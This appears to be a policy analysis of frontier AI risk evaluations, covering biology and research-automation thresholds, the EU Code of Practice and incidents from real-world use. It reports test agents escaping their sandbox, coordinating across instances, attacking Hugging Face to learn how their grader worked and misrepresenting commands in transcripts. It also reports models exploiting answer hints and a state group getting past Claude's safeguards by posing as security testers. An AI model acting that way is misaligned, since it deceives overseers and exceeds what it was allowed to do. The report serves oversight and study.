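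The labelled examples make OpenAI's version easier, so a higher pass mark is reasonable. But nobody knows what score on this task would indicate that a model is dangerous. OpenAI describes its mark as preliminary and based on expert guidance. It used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the marks for three newer tests, and says the marks were difficult to choose. Astra scored below the mark on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. This verdict depends more directly on pass marks than Anthropic's CB-2 verdict does, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

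The scores also involve judgement. In a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%, against a pass mark of 80%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that safety training can't hide an ability, and this raised the score to 90%. That is the right approach for estimating what a model could do without safeguards, but it means that 16 of the 54 answers counted as correct were refusals.

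A very low score can also be misleading. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, although random guessing would score about 20%, so a lack of biological knowledge alone can't explain the result. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had used a variable name containing "single_true" to infer that there was only one right answer.

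### Measuring research instead of tasks

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI.

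Anthropic used to rely more on suites of research tasks with human scores for comparison. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of these tasks, so Anthropic didn't test Mythos 5.1 on them. It now relies mostly on its staff's experience of using the model and on measures of the company's overall progress.

The old tasks were proxies, so someone had to argue that a model that could do them would also speed up research. Measuring the pace of research removes that step, and the measure can't saturate the way a fixed set of tasks does. Researchers who use a model for their daily work also see how it handles vague goals and unreliable feedback, which short tasks tend to leave out.

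The main difficulty is estimating how much of an increase in the pace of progress came from AI, for example if the pace doubles in a year when the company also doubles its computing power. AI could also have a large effect without any visible acceleration. Anthropic believes that using its models has been a key factor in *maintaining* its current pace. Suppose progress on some index of capability would have fallen from 15 points a year to 7 without AI, but stayed at 15 with it. Progress would be more than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the trend line would show no acceleration.

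Individual productivity is easier to ask about than overall progress, but the two can differ. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it less than doubled the pace of overall progress. Both estimates could be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes half of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets done 1.6 times as fast. If it speeds up two thirds of the work by the same amount, the whole job gets done twice as fast. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

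A measure of past progress can also confirm that a model has sped up research only after it has happened, whereas a good set of tasks could show that it is about to happen. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained adds to the delay.

Two numerical measures support the verdict. In CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, so a lower score counts against the first condition. On the second measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, Mythos 5.1 scores 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169, and Opus 5 scores 161. That interval is too wide to show whether the newer model is better.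 Anthropic interprets an earlier jump in the index, at Mythos Preview, as a one-time shift and not the start of faster growth, which is possible but hard to establish from a handful of later models.

Another problem is that the company is rating its own work. Anthropic wrote the threshold, collects and interprets the data, and decides whether it has crossed the line, and crossing it could hurt the company. Its staff know the models better than anyone outside, so their judgement is valuable evidence. But Anthropic redacted many of the leading indicators of acceleration from its August 2026 risk report because they are too sensitive to publish. It still rated the risk as low in that report, but with less confidence than before because the task suites had saturated and there were early signs of possible acceleration.

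METR provided a partial outside check. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days and ran a few tests, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, which supports Anthropic on the first condition. METR said it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and it didn't assess how Anthropic calculates its rate of progress. Outsiders would most want a check on the twofold measure, but the evidence for it still comes only from Anthropic.

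### What developers have to explain

Under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, developers are expected to put more of this reasoning in writing. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

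For each risk, a signatory agrees to develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and build a risk model from the scenarios and other evidence. It then estimates how probable and severe the harm would be, and uses criteria it set beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tests should be valid both inside and outside the laboratory. The signatory explains all this in a report to the EU's AI Office.

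The published determinations for Astra and Mythos 5.1 cover the first half of that list much better than the second. OpenAI derived its tests for High from past incidents, and Anthropic describes the attacker in CB-2 precisely. But both determinations mainly make claims about capability. Anthropic calls the remaining risk "low" without giving a probability, and OpenAI calls its safeguards sufficient. The Code allows qualitative estimates, so this wording may be acceptable, but a reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. The AI Office may have information that isn't public.

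Reporting standards address the narrower problem of whether outsiders can interpret a test result. STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, starts with chemical and biological tests and asks developers to report which threat a test relates to, how they built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how people performed, and how they interpreted the results. Anthropic's account of its RNA test does well by this standard because it gives the number of attempts, the time and token limits, and the human comparison group. The interpretation is harder to follow because the final verdict depended on experts' impressions of the model's originality and judgement, a step that a developer could leave unexplained even if it reported every test perfectly.

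Outsiders have criticised that step before. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that earlier model but thought the company's process for reaching such decisions "is breaking down". These opinions are compatible, because a weak process can still give the right answer while models are clearly below a threshold. The weakness matters more once models get close to the threshold, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 did.

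### Which tests are worth requiring

More evidence would help, but evaluations cost money, computing power and staff time, and can delay a release. A paper in *Science*, "The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations", proposes three conditions that a test should meet before anyone requires it. In Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by a company whose chief executive is one of the paper's authors, they are:

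- *Suitable*: the test provides meaningful information about the risk.
- *Necessary*: no less burdensome test would be equally effective.
- *Balanced*: the information is worth the cost.

Some of the developers' choices look reasonable by these conditions. Anthropic's old research tasks were no longer suitable once models beat the best human scores. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work. It may also skip uplift trials for models that are no more capable than earlier ones, since the trials take a lot of effort and are unlikely to change the assessment.

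The last condition is the hardest to apply because the value of a test's information is harder to measure than the test's costs. A developer that already applies the CB-1 safeguards as a precaution learns little of practical use from proving that its model is CB-1, and Anthropic says that it may spend less time on such questions once the safeguards are in place. But a government deciding whether DNA suppliers must screen their customers, or a developer planning to publish the weights of a similar model, would also want to know whether the capability is real. A regulator that weighs the cost of a test only against its value to the developer running it will therefore require too few tests.

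## Incidents and real-world use

Once people are using an AI model, researchers can compare predictions about it with records of real attacks. These records can contradict a risk model outright. They can also supply base rates, such as how many gangs attack a certain kind of company each year and how often they succeed.

### Checking a forecast against losses

Murray and colleagues would review a risk model if it predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses then stayed flat. Such a comparison can clearly show that a model is wrong only when the predicted rise is large. In the invented example of 50 criminal groups, there were 10 successful attacks a year without AI. A risk model that predicted 100 would plainly be wrong if only 10 happened. When AI improved only the malware step, however, the prediction was 14, and even if that were correct, about 18% of years would have 10 or fewer attacks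 by chance.

Losses could also stay flat because defenders improved as fast as attackers did, or because safeguards kept most criminals from making full use of the model. The forecast of damage would then be too high, but the estimate of how much unrestricted AI helps an attacker might still be right. Losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Separating these explanations requires knowing which attacks involved AI, but Murray and colleagues report that there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI systems.

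They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, though a loose one. At the 95% confidence level, twenty years without an attack rule out only a yearly risk above 14%. It would take about 200 such years to rule out a yearly risk of 1.5%, which is the biosecurity experts' median estimate of the risk if AI matched top virologists.

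Years without incidents may also reflect few attempts. If only three groups tried to make a biological weapon in those twenty years, their failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. AI could then greatly increase the danger just by making more groups willing to try.

### A state group's use of Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

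People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. Claude searched for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. Some security specialists doubted that figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

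Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure uplift. Suppose the AI system did 900 hours of work and people did 100. If people would have done all 1,000 hours without the system, it reduced their labour to a tenth. But if they could have got the same results with 200 hours of well-chosen work, the system only halved their labour.

If "a handful" means four, the group broke into about 13% of its targets, with a 95% interval from 4% to 31%. That success rate could serve as a very rough base rate for AI-run espionage. Similarly, though, it can't show how much AI helped, because nobody knows how many of the same targets the group would have broken into without AI.

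The campaign is relevant to two estimates in the nine-scenario study. The simulated experts expected the AI systems of October 2025 to *lower* the risk from state espionage, because unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. Claude was indeed unreliable, and the operators had to check its results because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. But a well-resourced group still gave it most of the work, which suggests that it didn't make the group less effective.

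A later case is closer still to the study's espionage scenario, in which a state uses malware that keeps changing its form. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. Two campaigns are too few to refute an estimate of average yearly damage, but they are a good reason to doubt that AI reduces that damage.

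GTG-1002 also ran several intrusions at once with very little human time, which suggests that the number of attempts per attacker deserves more weight than the simulated experts gave it. But the case also supports their point that attacking more often is risky for the attacker, since the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

GTG-1002 also got past Claude's safeguards without stealing the model. The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and divided the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. An evaluator who asks a model to carry out a whole attack and sees it refuse would therefore overestimate how well the safeguards protect against this group.

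### What attackers ask for and what the tests cover

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did to the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The table compares the results with Google DeepMind's cost analysis of 13 famous attacks and with the tests described earlier.

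| Part of an attack | Cost analysis | Tests | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing malware | Most expensive phase, at 36% of the cost on average | Among DeepMind's 50 challenges | 67% |
| Avoiding detection | Not a separate phase | Often missing from earlier evaluations, and AISI's simulated networks don't penalise alarms | 84% |
| Moving between machines | Not a separate phase | A large part of AISI's simulated networks | 6.5% |
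| Running a whole attack with little supervision | Not a phase | AISI's simulated networks, one at a time | Unknown, since ATT&CK has no category for it |

The cost analysis matched real-world requests on malware, which was both the most expensive part of past attacks and one of the most common requests. The figure for avoiding detection supports the DeepMind team's complaint that existing evaluations often omitted this skill.

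However, how often attackers use AI for a step doesn't measure how much it helps them. Few accounts used Claude to move between machines, perhaps because it was bad at this, safeguards blocked it, or the attackers had other tools for it, which Anthropic can't see. This step is still worth testing, because GTG-1002 and other high-risk accounts did use Claude for it. The 54 accounts that did so averaged a risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may be circular, since the score depends partly on what the model contributed to the harm.

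GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the software the group built around Claude, which linked the steps and let the agent decide what to do next. A risk model that takes its steps from ATT&CK has no step for this ability, so, as with planning, the estimators have to remember to include it in every other factor.

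The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at finding riskier accounts, relative to the others, that alone would explain the whole increase. But they also point out that the accounts shifted somewhat from building malware towards work inside victims' networks, as one would expect if the attackers themselves had changed.

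Individual cases can test assumptions about who the attackers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. That looks like the kind of uplift Goemans and colleagues had in mind, where AI raises someone to a higher tier of skill. In the 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal who stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. An attacker like this doesn't pay for tokens, so the $1,000 budget in the power plant example wouldn't limit them.

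Anthropic concludes from cases like these that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases show that unsophisticated attackers can carry out such attacks, but not that they commonly do. Anthropic chose the cases as its most notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse".

### When the attackers were AI agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke, without anyone telling them to, into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents had got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet.

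METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, some after reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on their shared message board. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers but believed that the grading program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check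 how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Inferring capability from the incident takes fewer assumptions than inferring it from a simulated network, because Hugging Face was a real company and the agents used previously unknown flaws. But the incident shows what the agents could do as a group, and METR found that they reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. A test of one isolated agent would therefore understate what an attacker could do by running hundreds of them, and OpenAI expects attackers to adopt such groups deliberately.

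The incident also weakens one of the evaluators' main checks on their own tests, reading the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had misrepresented which command it had run at least once. All the examples METR saw were small. The agents were trying to deceive the grading program, but a human reader would have seen the same false record.

### A risk model without a human attacker

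The misuse models in the earlier sections don't describe this pathway. Goemans and colleagues' template lists seven tiers of attacker, all of them people or organisations. In the conclusion, Goemans and colleagues leave AI systems that act on their own to future research and call such capabilities "speculative". Every attack in the nine-scenario study also starts with a human group. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, but they have applied it extensively only to cyber misuse.

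Other researchers had considered the general danger. Shevlane and colleagues called for tests of models' inclinations in 2023, and METR's 2024 protocol was about AI systems that could do harm without waiting for a human. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer. With the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", roughly a group of AI agents that operates inside a developer without its permission. This risk model treated a developer's own agents as the source of danger, but it was part of work on misalignment, while the hacking exercises were part of work on misuse.

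Murray and colleagues' product of frequency, probability and harm can still represent this pathway if frequency counts agent runs instead of human attackers. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like this, the chance that at least one would do so was 86%. The runs also influenced each other, since one agent set up the main message board and the others found it. A risk model that multiplied the number of runs by a fixed rate would leave out how the behaviour spread.

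After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during these exercises. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But a widely used product may have far more than a hundred times as many runs as a test. The expected number of attempts could therefore be higher after release than before, although most users don't give their agents impossible hacking exercises.

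### Monitoring for attacks that nobody has modelled

Goemans and colleagues did make some provision for the unexpected. Their branch on novel attacks asks a developer for three kinds of evidence:

- *Monitoring.* The developer watches its own system, what others build with it, and the wider threat landscape, with help from governments and from groups that share information about attacks.
- *Revision.* A written protocol explains how the developer will update the safety case if a new threat appears.
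- *Emergency response.* Another protocol explains how it will take the system offline quickly if the safety case is failing.

The second defeater they list, after developers' incentives not to withdraw a product, is that harm may happen faster than anyone can notice and respond. They add that if a model's weights are published, monitoring may not catch harmful uses in time, and nobody can effectively take the model offline.

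The July incident supports the worry about speed. Barrett and colleagues' worked example allowed one day for detection and seven days in total. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on 8 July. The alert that led to their discovery came 11 days later, and OpenAI began stopping the exercises soon afterwards. It stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, 17 days after the agents regained access. The intrusion into Hugging Face had taken three days. Human criminals can be faster still. Anthropic describes one who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A seven-day response would be too slow to prevent the first loss from attacks like these, though it could prevent a repeat.

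OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the exercises, but they advised that the exercises didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

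This is a different failure from the two defeaters. A developer could show an auditor that it had monitoring and an emergency protocol, but both could fail if the people who received the alerts didn't understand them. Rehearsals with realistic alerts would be better evidence than a policy document. The template also applies only to deployment decisions, so it wouldn't have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

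The template's division into conventional and novel attacks is a problem here too, because it is not clear which branch should have covered GTG-1002. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Guru and colleagues could match every action in their sample to an existing ATT&CK category. Only the combination of actions was new. A developer could classify the campaign as conventional, test each step separately, and never test whether an agent can carry them out in combination.

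### Who finds the incidents

Every figure about misuse in this section comes from what one developer noticed on its own service, so none of them covers attackers who download a model and run it privately. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so careful attackers who revealed little are less likely to be in the sample.

Safeguards also affect what a developer can observe. In the cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities. It says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. If so, the lack of other cases is evidence that the safeguards or the restrictions on who can use Mythos are working, but not that the models are incapable of helping with misuse. A developer could therefore learn little from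 it about the risk of publishing the weights of a similar model.

METR keeps a public catalogue of incidents that agents cause themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44, including cases where agents escaped from test environments or faked results. Dividing 44 by the number of agent runs wouldn't give a usable base rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or unpublished. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the researchers given access to the models and their training data.

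At present, such investigations depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, gave it more than a thousand transcripts, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report discloses. METR also says it knew while writing and editing the report that it might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. It says this influenced some of its decisions, but it stands by its findings.
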